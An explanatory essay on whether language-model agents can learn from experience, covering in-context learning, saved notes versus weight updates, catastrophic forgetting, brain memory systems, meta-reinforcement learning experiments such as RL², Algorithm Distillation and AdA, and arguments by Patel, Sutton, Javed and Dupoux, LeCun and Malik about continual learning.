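# Can current AI systems learn from experience? In-context adaptation, durable learning and exploration in language model agents

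## What it means for an AI system to learn

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It runs on a neural network, a large collection of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. The weights start random. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with a target and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Further rounds of training steer the model towards useful and acceptable answers. Once the developer deploys the model, making it available to users, the weights normally stay fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the magazine Transformer, explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights.

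A deployed model still responds to whatever text is in its context window, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has pasted in. If the window contains three worked examples of an odd date format, a capable model will usually continue in that format without any change to its weights. This is in-context adaptation, which researchers often call in-context learning. Context windows can be large. Transformer puts two million tokens at about 25 novels.

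In an agent, the model runs in a loop. It acts, for example by clicking a button or running a command, then sees the result and acts again. The software around the model, called the harness, determines what the model sees at each step, what is saved and which tools are available. Long jobs fill the context window, so many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the long history with a summary. The model can then no longer see anything the summary omits, even though the job is still running.

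Whether in-context adaptation counts as learning depends on what the word means. Transformer reserves it for changes to the weights, so a deployed model cannot, more or less by definition, learn from its mistakes. A broader and more informative definition counts any change in behaviour that experience causes. The questions are then how long the change lasts and how far it generalises.

### Day one, day two and the next job

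Suppose a clerk and an agent each start work on an unfamiliar invoicing system that has no manual. The system rejects an invoice unless the cost code is entered before the supplier's name, and the only message it shows is "Error 14."

On day one, the clerk and the agent both get Error 14. The clerk changes the amount, then the date, then the order of the fields, and the invoice goes through. The agent may well do the same, possibly faster, and neither has trouble for the rest of the day. On day two, the clerk types the cost code first without thinking about it. The agent starts a new session with only its standing instructions in its context window, so it gets Error 14 again unless something saved the rule that the cost code goes first.

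A year later the clerk moves to a firm with different software, where the rule about cost codes is useless. She still learns faster than she did the first time, because she now tries things on a dummy invoice, changes one field at a time and keeps a list of error codes. The agent arrives at the new firm with the habits it got from training. These may be excellent, but unless something carried over from the first firm, they are the same habits it started with there.

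The story contains three separate achievements:

- Working out a rule during a task. In a model with fixed weights, this is in-context adaptation.
- Keeping the rule for later. A change that outlasts the session it came from is durable learning.
- Getting better at approaching new tasks. "Change one field at a time" is a meta-strategy, a reusable way of tackling unfamiliar problems, and here experience has improved it. The dummy invoice is a piece of exploration: it earns nothing, and the clerk submits it for the information.

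Continual learning is the name for doing this over a long run of experiences, improving as they accumulate without losing earlier gains.

A language model's strong performance or good exploration on a first task is no evidence that it will improve with experience, although in people these abilities usually occur together. The model's training text contains many accounts of careful troubleshooting, and it can pick up good exploration habits from those. A system shows improvement when it does better on a later task *because of* its experience with an earlier one. Researchers can test for this by putting the same system through the same series of tasks twice, once in a stateful run, where it keeps its experience of earlier tasks, and once in a stateless run, where it does not. The gain is the stateful score minus the stateless score, and it can be zero even for a system that scores very well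 on every task.

### Harlow's learning sets

Psychologists had a version of this measurement in the 1940s. *Learning to learn* (Thomas, 2019) credits the anthropologist Gregory Bateson with an early statement of the idea in 1942. Bateson called the slope of an ordinary learning curve the rate of "proto-learning". He called the steepening of that slope over a series of similar experiments on the same subject "deutero-learning". He illustrated the idea with hypothetical graphs, and in 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow published graphs of real data.

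In each problem, Harlow's monkeys chose between two objects, one of which had food under it. The same object stayed correct for a small number of trials, and then a new problem began with a new pair. The first trial of each problem can only be a guess, so experience cannot raise accuracy on it above 50%. The second trial shows whether the monkeys have learned how to solve such problems, because the first trial has already revealed which object is correct. According to *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972), the monkeys got 52% of second trials right on their first eight problems and more than 90% right over the last 112 of the 344 problems. They had learned a strategy that Harlow's student Marvin Levine called "win-stay, lose-shift", which means choosing the same object again if it had food under it and switching if it did not.

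Medin rules out two mundane explanations for the monkeys' improvement. The correct objects had no common feature that the monkeys could have learned to recognize, and animals in experiments of this kind usually get a lot of practice with the apparatus beforehand. The monkeys had become better at learning. Harlow called the result a learning set and described it as "the learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters". His description does not extend to other kinds of situations.

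Harlow also guessed that the monkeys kept the general skill and lost the individual solutions, which would make them the reverse of an agent with a good notebook and no better technique. That guess looks wrong. Medin cites an experiment in which four monkeys, after extensive training on 72 pairs of objects, still chose correctly about 90% of the time between 30 and 210 days later. (Some apparent memory in such studies may be taste. In one set of experiments the retention losses fell only on problems where the monkey's first choice had been wrong, so a monkey that simply went back to its favourite object would have looked as if it remembered.)

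The skill was also narrower than the headline figure suggests. In one study, 2,000 practice trials on six pairs of objects left monkeys no better at new problems than monkeys without that practice. In another, animals trained on new problems throughout did better on fresh ones than animals that kept practising with familiar objects. Variety wasn't always necessary, though, since one group did very well after practising on every combination of only four objects. When three monkeys moved from telling colours apart to telling shapes apart, their second-trial choices fell back to chance, but they then improved faster than they had with colours. Medin thinks the monkeys need not have formed an abstract concept to do any of this, because the expectation of reward, generalizing from one problem to the next, could be enough. So although a rising curve is good evidence that a learner has improved,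 it is weak evidence of how the improvement happened.

Comparisons between species were misleading because the problems suited some animals' senses better than others', and the same concern applies to comparing people with models. Thomas recounts how researchers ranked animals by their second-trial scores. A rhesus monkey reached 85% after 400 problems, while a rat reached only 60% after 1,800. J. M. Warren, the psychologist who started the practice, later disowned it because the problems were visual and primates have unusually good eyesight. When Thomas and a colleague gave three rats problems based on smell, the rats averaged 81% on the second trial across problems 16 to 60. The two rat figures aren't directly comparable because the problems were of different kinds, but the smell result makes it hard to treat 60% as a measure of how well rats learn.

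### Where a change can be stored

An agent's experience can be stored in three places. One is the context window, which holds the failed attempts, the error messages and the eventual success in full detail. When the session ends, the agent loses all of this, including the rule about cost codes, the evidence for it and the list of things that didn't work.

Saved text is the second place an agent can keep what it learns. The agent or its harness can write "enter the cost code before the supplier" to a file and load the file the next morning. Transformer compares this to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. A note lasts as long as the file does, but it helps only if it contains the right line and the agent reads that line in a later session.

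The third place to store a lesson is the model's weights. A lesson trained into the weights takes up no space in the context window and doesn't have to be retrieved, and it could in principle change how the model approaches everything. Training the model a little every night on what happened that day would therefore seem natural.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A network uses the same weights to produce many different outputs, so a change that fixes one answer can spoil others. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* describes this problem in a network that maps streams of speech to words. If the finished network is then trained on only a single new word, the rapid changes needed to fit that word overwrite other words that rely on the same connections.

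New learning disrupts old memories in people too, but less abruptly. Robert French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* describes an experiment in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the old pairs fairly gradually. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen ran a comparable experiment on a neural network. They trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding one (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and the reversed versions), then on the sums that involve adding two. French writes that its forgetting of the old sums was "anything but gradual". Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. Transformer reports that it persists in modern language models, although developers can limit the damage by mixing old material in with the new, among other methods.

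Any learner faces a trade-off between plasticity and stability. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* states that a network's connections have to be plastic enough to take in new data and stable enough to protect old memories. Larger adjustments to the weights make learning faster but do more damage to those memories. A deployed model with fixed weights is perfectly stable but not plastic at all. A file of notes avoids the trade-off, since adding a line leaves the other lines intact. But a file does not, by itself, find the pattern that runs through a hundred entries, which slow training does well.

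### Fast and slow learning in the brain

The best-known account of how brains cope is that they use two learning systems. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) starts from patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. Surgeons removed large parts of it, along with neighbouring tissue, from a patient known as HM. His intellect survived, and apparently so did his older memories, but his memory was profoundly impaired for anything that happened after the operation or in the weeks and months before it. Patients with this kind of damage can still learn skills through practice, such as tracing a figure while watching their hand in a mirror.

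On this account, the hippocampus stores each new episode quickly. It then reinstates the episode many times in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slightly changing the connections there each time. Two findings from rats support this. Rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience performed at chance when later tested on it, while rats that lost the hippocampus after a longer delay did much better, which suggests that the memory had moved by then. Recordings from 50 to 100 hippocampal cells also showed that patterns of joint activity from a rat's exploration recurred in its sleep afterwards but were absent from its sleep beforehand.

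McClelland and colleagues use a neural network to explain why the brain doesn't store new experiences directly in the neocortex. The network learns facts about living things, such as that a robin can fly and a salmon can swim. The facts are interleaved rather than taught one at a time until mastered, and each presentation changes the weights slightly. Adjustments that pull in opposite directions cancel, while those that many facts agree on build up. After enough passes, the network has similar internal patterns for similar creatures, so it can extend what it has learned about one bird to another. Building this structure requires slow learning, which is a bad way to learn about danger. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, give the example of a lion at a watering hole, where an animal has to learn from one encounter. Storing that encounter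 through one large change to the slow network could damage what the animal knows about harmless creatures, so a separate fast store is useful.

The roles of the hippocampus and neocortex overlap. Kumaran and colleagues add that the neocortex can absorb a new fact quickly when the fact fits what it already stores. Singh and Schapiro (2026), in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, review evidence that the hippocampus also picks up regularities across experiences, often within minutes. They propose that one pathway inside it keeps episodes apart while another blends them.

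Writers on AI who map this scheme on to language models agree that the weights correspond to the neocortex but disagree about what corresponds to the hippocampus. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) assigns that role to in-context learning, together with working memory. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory methods, assigns it to external memory that the model can consult. According to Transformer, current models have no equivalent. Saved text seems the closest match in duration, because hippocampal memories last at least weeks, while a context window empties at the end of the session. On any of these mappings, replay is normally missing after deployment. Developers can fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller body of material), which *A Theory of Appropriateness* compares to what happens in sleep, but no process routinely does this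 for an agent that met Error 14 yesterday.

The human standard is also imperfect. People forget: the Transformer article mentions that its writer passed calculus twelve years ago and expects to fail it now, and the clerk may have to rediscover the rule about cost codes after a month's holiday. Practice at one kind of task can make a person "exam-wise or taxform-wise", in the words of *The psychology of learning*, and skill with tax forms may not help with invoices. Old habits can even get in the way. At her next firm, the clerk may waste a morning entering the cost code first in a system that requires it last. She also keeps a notebook, so a fair comparison lets the agent have one too.

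## How a model with fixed weights adapts inside its context

On day one of the invoice example, the agent gets past Error 14 although none of its weights has changed. This is possible because each action depends on both the weights and the history of the session so far, and the history keeps growing. In symbols,

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, o_t).$$

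Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $h_t$ is the list of every observation $o$, action $a$ and reward $r$ up to step $t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ turns that history into a probability for each possible next action. Before the first rejection, nothing in the history favours entering the cost code first. Afterwards the history contains a failed attempt and an error message, so the same $\theta$ gives different probabilities. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls such a policy an "algorithm" once its history is long enough to span several attempts, because the policy can then contain a procedure for improving.

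Durable learning needs a further rule, one that writes to something the next session will use:

$$m' = W(m, h) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \theta' = U(\theta, h).$$

The rule $W$ edits saved text $m$, and the rule $U$ edits the weights. The edited text $m'$ affects the model's response as part of the history, because the fixed weights process it like any other text in the context window. A weight update can change the response to any history, including an empty one.

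The formula allows behaviour to depend on the history, but doesn't guarantee that this is useful. A policy could ignore $h_t$, or resubmit the same invoice after every rejection. Whether a longer history leads to better actions depends on the weights $\theta$ learned in training.

### Two accounts of in-context learning

One account starts from the fact that documents are coherent. A model predicts the rest of a recipe better if it has worked out that the text is a recipe. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that training on such documents teaches a model to infer a hidden property of the text, which they call a latent concept. When a prompt contains worked examples, the model infers what the examples have in common and continues accordingly. Written out, it averages its predictions for an answer $y$ to a question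 $x$ over the possible tasks $c$, weighting each task by its probability given the examples $D$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid D).$$

Suppose a model's training data contained three times as many month-first dates as day-first ones, so it starts with a probability of 75% for month-first and 25% for day-first. The prompt contains one example, in which 05/06 means 5 June. If that example is certain under the day-first format and has a 1% chance of appearing by mistake under the month-first format, the probability of day-first rises from 25% to about 97%.

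Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a small synthetic dataset. Networks trained on it learned in context and reproduced some oddities of large models, such as being sensitive to example order and sometimes performing worse with examples than without. Much of the early support came from toy settings like this one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) proposes checking the account directly by comparing a network's outputs with nearly exact Bayesian predictions computed for small problems.

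The other account holds that the network runs a learning algorithm during its forward pass, the single run of computation from input to output. Suppose the context contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and the task is to find the $w$ for which $y = w \cdot x$. Gradient descent, the error-reducing procedure that developers use to train networks, can start at $w = 0$ and take one step of size $\eta$. Its prediction for a new input $x_q$ is then

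$$\hat{y}_q = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain attention layers that compute sums of much the same form. An attention layer compares the current item with each earlier one and adds up the earlier items' contents, weighted by how well each matches. So a simplified attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent on the examples in the context while its weights stay fixed, and a stack of layers can perform several. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) describes such a construction and reports strong evidence that small attention-only transformers learn it when trained on simple regression problems.

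Later work qualified this. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that the existence of weights that let a transformer implement an algorithm doesn't show that training will find them. The evidence that training does find them came from random linear-regression problems, which are very different from tasks involving invoices. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that the learned procedure is a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope, rather than gradient descent. With the two examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 estimates $w$ as 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, while a second-order method can reach the right answer, 2, in a single step.

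The Bayesian and algorithmic accounts can both be true, since one describes which answer the network approximates and the other how it gets there. But they suggest different limits. If the model is doing Bayesian inference over known tasks, a task with zero prior probability stays at zero however many examples the prompt contains. A linear regression procedure could fit a line that never appeared in training, though it would still fail on a relationship that isn't linear. The evidence on such generalisation is mixed. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work in which transformers generalised to classes of function absent from their training. *In-Context Learning Generalization Limits*, a summary of other research, reports little evidence of meaningful generalisation beyond the training data. According to *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*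 (2026), it is also unknown how the parts of a transformer interact to adapt to a sequence.

### When a network uses its context

A network can sometimes do well in training by memorising answers in its weights instead of learning to use the context. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified model in which a gate chooses between a predictor based on the weights and one based on the context. The paper identifies properties of the training data that make in-context learning appear and then disappear with further training.

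Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave people and small transformers versions of a task that they could solve from memory or from context. In the version for people, each trial showed an image surrounded by a ring of seven images and seven digits. The ring included a copy of the central image, and the correct digit was always three steps clockwise from that copy. Participants weren't told this rule, but they saw the correct answer after every trial. They could succeed by finding the rule or by memorising which digit went with which image.

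The experimenters varied how often images repeated across the 150 training trials, from a different image in every trial to a single image in 139 of them. Two tests without feedback then distinguished the two strategies. One used new images, so only the rule could help. The other used familiar images but left the copy out of the ring, so only memory could help. Chance accuracy was about 10%.

| Learner and training | New images (rule) | Familiar images (memory) |
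|---|---|---|
| People, every image different | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| People, one image dominant | 17.0% | 97.4% |
| Transformers, every image different | about 100% | chance |
| Transformers, one image dominant | near chance | near 100% |

People's accuracy during training did not depend on which set of images they saw, so their training scores did not show which strategy they had learned. In a third test, the rule and the memorised answer conflicted, and both kinds of learner tended to follow the strategy their training had favoured. A preregistered replication with 120 new participants found the same trade-off in people.

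When half the training trials came from a varied set and half from a repetitive one, shuffled together, 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people learned both strategies, as measured by doing well on both tests.

People and transformers responded differently when the experimenters presented the varied and repetitive material in separate blocks. People who saw the varied images first did better on the rule test than people who saw them last, and the two groups did equally well on the memory test. The transformers learned whichever strategy the first block favoured and then lost it during the second, another case of catastrophic forgetting. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) describes a similar contrast, in which teaching in blocks helps people on some tasks but generally causes catastrophic forgetting in networks.

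The human half of that finding is weaker than the main result. With 50 people per group, the Bayes factor for the difference on the rule test was 5.3, which is moderate support. For a combined index of how well each person had learned both strategies, it was just under 1, so the data hardly favoured an effect over no effect. (The paper's methods section also lists the two block orders the opposite way round from its results section, which looks like a labelling slip, since the abstract and discussion agree with the results.)

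In a transformer that had learned the rule, one attention component attached each image's information to the digit three positions ahead, and another compared the images with the central one to find a match. To compare this with people, the experimenters blurred the ring and had participants uncover parts of it with a mouse. Participants with varied training visited the matching image on 84.5% of rule-test trials and usually went on to the correct digit, while those with repetitive training visited the matching image on 43.0%. The transformer processed every image in the ring at once, whereas people followed only the one they needed. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield warn against inferring a shared algorithm from this comparison. *Linguistics and human brain*, a review that discusses the experiment, also describes direct evidence of shared mechanisms as limited.

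### Training a network to explore

In the ring task, everything the learner needs is on the screen. An agent facing an unfamiliar invoicing system has to produce its own evidence by acting. Developers can train this into fixed weights with meta-reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a network so that actions leading to reward become more likely. The meta version, in the form that relies on memory, has two nested loops:

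1. Draw a task at random from a large family, such as a new maze.
2. Let the agent make $K$ attempts at the task with its weights fixed, keeping its history from one attempt to the next. This is the inner loop.
3. Adjust the weights to raise the total reward over all $K$ attempts, clear the history and draw another task. This is the outer loop.

After training, only the inner loop runs. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) distinguish this approach from gradient-based methods such as MAML, whose inner loop also changes the weights, starting from values chosen to make a few updates effective.

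The total in step 3 is what makes exploration pay. If $R_k$ is the reward from attempt $k$, the objectives for one attempt and for $K$ attempts, averaged over tasks $M$, are

$$J_1(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_M[R_1], \qquad J_K(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_M\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k\right].$$

A simple example is a task with two levers, where one gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. The rewarded lever stays the same throughout a task, but either lever is equally likely to be the rewarded one in the next task. With a single attempt per task, a policy that pulls the left lever with probability $p$ earns $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$ on average. Every policy therefore does equally well, so the outer loop has nothing to reinforce.

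With ten attempts, a policy that stays after a success and switches after a failure earns on average 0.5 on the first attempt and 1 on each of the other nine, for a total of 9.5. A policy that ignores its history earns 5. Training on ten attempts therefore rewards the first policy, which is the "win-stay, lose-shift" strategy that Harlow's monkeys learned.

If we add a third lever that always pays 0.6, the best policy under the single-attempt objective is to pull it every time, so training discourages trying the others. Over ten attempts, the safe lever earns 6, while finding the lever that pays 1 still earns 9.5 on average. Exploring earns an average of 0.1 less on the first attempt, but it comes out ahead with as few as two attempts (1.5 against 1.2).

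Whether training rewards exploration depends on the period over which it adds up reward. If a long job counts as a single attempt, training can still reward exploration within that job, because an early test can save time later in it. But in that case training doesn't reward gathering information that becomes useful only in the next job.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent network in this way. The network reads one step at a time and carries an internal state forward, which they kept between attempts at the same task but reset between tasks. Their lever problems had between 5 and 50 levers, each with its own unknown chance of giving a reward. With 5 levers and 10 pulls, the trained network averaged a total reward of 6.7, compared with 5.0 for random pulling and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a hand-designed method that is optimal in a closely related setting.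 With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when Duan and colleagues trained it to imitate that method, so the shortfall came from the outer loop, not from a limit on what fixed weights can do.

They also trained a network on small mazes, giving it two attempts at each. In new small mazes, its successful routes averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second, so it was using information from the first attempt. When it was given more attempts than in training, it did not improve further, and its successful routes averaged 43 or 44 steps on the third to fifth. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and even that network occasionally failed to retain the target's location.

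Laskin and colleagues introduced Algorithm Distillation, which uses imitation to teach a transformer to explore. An ordinary reinforcement learning program first learns many separate tasks from scratch, and the researchers save its whole record on each, from its first clumsy attempts until it is competent. They then train the transformer to predict the next action from the preceding stretch of the record. Because the program keeps improving, the transformer must anticipate the improvement to predict well. After training, the transformer acts in new tasks with its weights fixed, and the results of its own actions fill its context.

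One test put the agent in a dark room where it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of positions appeared in training. The transformer reached near-optimal performance on mostly unseen combinations. An otherwise identical transformer trained only on expert play failed to explore in most of the environments. In a related navigation task, the transformer learned a near-optimal procedure only when its context was long enough to span two to four attempts.

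This is relevant to language models because their training text also contains records of people getting things wrong and then right. The analogy is limited, since Laskin and colleagues used complete records, marked with rewards, from narrow families of tasks. They also note that most earlier demonstrations of in-context learning showed models learning from examples in a prompt rather than from their own trial and error.

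In the largest of these experiments, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Hidden rules determined what happened when objects touched. Two objects might combine into the one the agent needed, or the wrong pair might vanish. AdA trained on one to six attempts per task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. It typically tried different combinations until it found one that worked, then repeated it more efficiently.

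AdA improved with extra attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. With only one attempt, it scored as well as a comparison agent trained only on single attempts, so learning to explore had not lowered its single-attempt score. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA's scores rose about as steeply over repeated attempts as those of human players, though the comparison slightly favors AdA because the players reported lag in the controls.

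AdA's weights set the limits on its exploration. The team cleared its memory between tasks, so it began every new task with the same habits and got no better at exploring after training ended. It also stopped improving after 13 attempts at a task. Training on up to 24 attempts let it keep improving over many more attempts, especially with a longer memory, but a longer memory alone didn't help. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation extremely rare in its training world.

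## The dispute over whether context can replace changes to the weights

A large language model has much broader training than AdA and can save notes between jobs. Researchers agree that these models adapt within a session, but disagree about whether broad training and saved notes are enough for them to keep improving after training ends. In particular, they disagree about whether saved text can preserve what a person would have learned from the same work, and how much it matters if it can't.

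### Patel's saxophone

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), host Dwarkesh Patel reports spending more than a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools for his show. He had models tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post and co-write essays. These short, text-in, text-out tasks should suit a language model well, but he rates the models five out of ten at them. It bothers him more that the models don't improve. His human editors became very good by noticing small things about the audience and his taste, whereas with a model he could only keep rewriting the instructions.

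He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who get one attempt each. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student would learn to play the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

The analogy is only partly fair, because Patel's students are beginners, while every new session of a language model starts with everything the model learned in training. A professional clarinettist might play the saxophone quite well from another clarinettist's notes on it. But this difference doesn't undermine the main premise that practice teaches some things no player can write down in a form another player could use.

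Patel's own work gives mixed support for that premise. When he co-writes an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs are bad. He rewrites one, shows the model his version, and its suggestions for the next paragraph improve. So text in the context window does convey some of his taste, but only until the session ends. Compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, doesn't reliably preserve such information. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation it had worked out with him because the summary had omitted the reason for it. A better summary would have prevented that mistake, so it is stronger evidence that the summary was poor than that the knowledge couldn't be written down. Patel expects summaries to work worse outside software, where less of the work is already text.

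One reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay disputes Patel's claim that reinforcement learning differs in kind from human learning. It argues that people at work probably notice when something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but the reply treats both as shrinking differences of degree. It adds that ordinary fine-tuning plus a little reinforcement learning would probably fix the problems with Patel's podcast tasks, and that in software engineering models usually fail for reasons other than an inability to learn on the job. These points count against Patel's pessimism but don't support the case for context, since the proposed training would still change the weights.

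Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, bases a second argument on what AI companies pay for. An industry of suppliers builds them training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this effort is pointless, because a model could pick up Excel the way a new employee does. If they won't, he argues, then artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines roughly as AI that can automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, isn't close.

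Patel considers two possible explanations. The first is that companies are only building an automated AI researcher, which will then discover how to learn efficiently. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century, and he points out that an automated researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides. The second is that teaching a skill once, before release, is more efficient than having every copy learn it again. He accepts this for common tools, but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. He gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. Someone who works on AI told her that training a network to do this would be easy. Patel replies that it isn't worth building a training pipeline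 for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task.

The dilemma seems a weaker argument than the macrophage example. A company that expected on-the-job learning in three years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel this year, so its spending is poor evidence of what it expects. The macrophage example identifies a real gap but doesn't establish what would fill it. A model that could look at forty labelled slides in its context window might need no training pipeline.

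### Whether imitation can teach a model to keep learning

A more technical argument concerns where language models get their abilities. The first and largest stage of their training teaches them to imitate text. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict each next move of a different kind of network as that network learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. The transformer's weights are then frozen. The other network improved because an update rule kept changing its weights. The transformer has to reproduce the effect of those changes without changing its own weights, using only the temporary values it computes from its context.

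An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search through every possible program until it found the player's own learning algorithm, and then run that. A real transformer is limited to the computations that fit in its forward pass, and there is no particular reason for any of these to match a different network learning by a different update rule over millions of steps. On this argument, the only practical way to find out where a large learning process leads is to run it and actually change the weights.

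This implies that imitating a person at one stage of learning is different from imitating the learning itself. A model can write like the clerk from the invoicing example, or like a clerk who has taken a month's course in accounting, because its training text includes both kinds of writing. It doesn't follow that the model can go through the change itself, especially over years and in a field nobody has written about yet. No notebook would let a 15-year-old do the work of the 35-year-old expert she might become. If the argument is right, language models with frozen weights wouldn't develop new sciences during a century of isolation, as a group of people would.

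Algorithm Distillation shows that pure imitation can teach a short learning process. This seems to be a direct counterexample to the argument, but the tasks were small and closely related, so it remains unclear whether imitation can teach a long one. The argument also applies only to imitation. AdA learned to explore through reinforcement learning across tasks, and developers now train language models with reinforcement learning too. An agent can also write and run code that trains a second network. Such an agent can keep learning, but only because some weights are changing, which is consistent with the argument that continued learning requires weight changes.

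### A world too big to learn in advance

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed base their argument on the "big world hypothesis". *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as the claim that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Faster computers help less than one might expect, because the world becomes more complex as they spread. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton calls the hypothesis obvious because the world contains many other agents. Any agent therefore has to rely on severe approximations. It does best with an approximation that suits the part of the world it is in, and must change that approximation when it moves elsewhere.

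For example, suppose there are 1,000 suppliers, each with its own rule for invoices, and an agent has room for ten rules. Invoices arrive in blocks of 100 from one supplier at a time. If the agent's ten rules never change, it knows the right rule for 1% of suppliers. If it instead gets the first five invoices of each block wrong while it works out the new rule, then overwrites an old rule with it, it gets 95% of invoices right.

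*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) turns the idea into two requirements for a test environment. More capacity should always improve the agent's performance, and the best possible agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning. Later work objects to setting the agent's capacity limit by hand, as the toy example does by allowing ten rules. *The World Is Bigger!* instead describes a setting in which an agent of any capacity is limited because it is part of the environment.

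In the toy example, the second agent has to store the current supplier's rule somewhere, but a line in the context window would do. So a big world is a reason to keep adapting, but concluding that the weights must change requires a further premise. Sutton supplies one in the Sequoia Capital interview, where he argues that a language model formed its concepts by changing its weights and should be able to do that more than once. Javed accepts that some of what a system learns can stay in context, but still thinks the weights have to be open to revision. He gives the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, and over two or three years they learn to do it again by watching their feet. Their brains replace knowledge about their bodies that had been true for twenty years.

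Neither Sutton nor Javed thinks the obstacle is permanent. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. Javed, however, doubts that anyone could apply their methods to an existing model, and would train a new one from scratch. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents of this kind.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the opposing "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that different networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. If that is right, an agent trained in rich enough simulations could move into the real world without further learning. When the Sequoia Capital interviewer raised self-driving cars, which some companies train largely in simulation, Javed answered that engineers had kept correcting the simulator whenever it differed from real roads. In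 his view, the engineers were doing the continual learning, and the agent should do it instead.

### Who chooses what to learn

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) make a similar complaint about AI development as a whole. A toddler can learn about a new toy by banging it about, watching another child, following an instruction or thinking about it, and switches between these without help. An AI company uses a separate method for each kind of learning, and its engineers choose the data and decide which method comes next.

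The proposed design has three parts. System A learns by observation, as a model does when it predicts text or video. It scales well to large amounts of data, but it can't select the data it needs and struggles to distinguish causes from correlations. System B learns by action, as in reinforcement learning. It can discover solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but needs many attempts. Each can make up for the other's weakness, because A can give B a model of the world to plan with, and B can collect the data that A lacks. System M, the controller, uses signals such as prediction error and uncertainty to decide when each system learns, what it learns from and when to replay episodes from memory.

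Dupoux and colleagues propose using simulated evolution to find a good starting design. An inner loop lets A and B learn over one agent's life, and an outer loop adjusts the starting design based on how that life went. This resembles the nested loops of meta-reinforcement learning, except that the inner loop changes weights. The search would take a great deal of computation, because each life gives the outer loop only one data point and it might need millions. They think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away, and describe current ways of adapting models while they run as "minor variations" on a rigid system.

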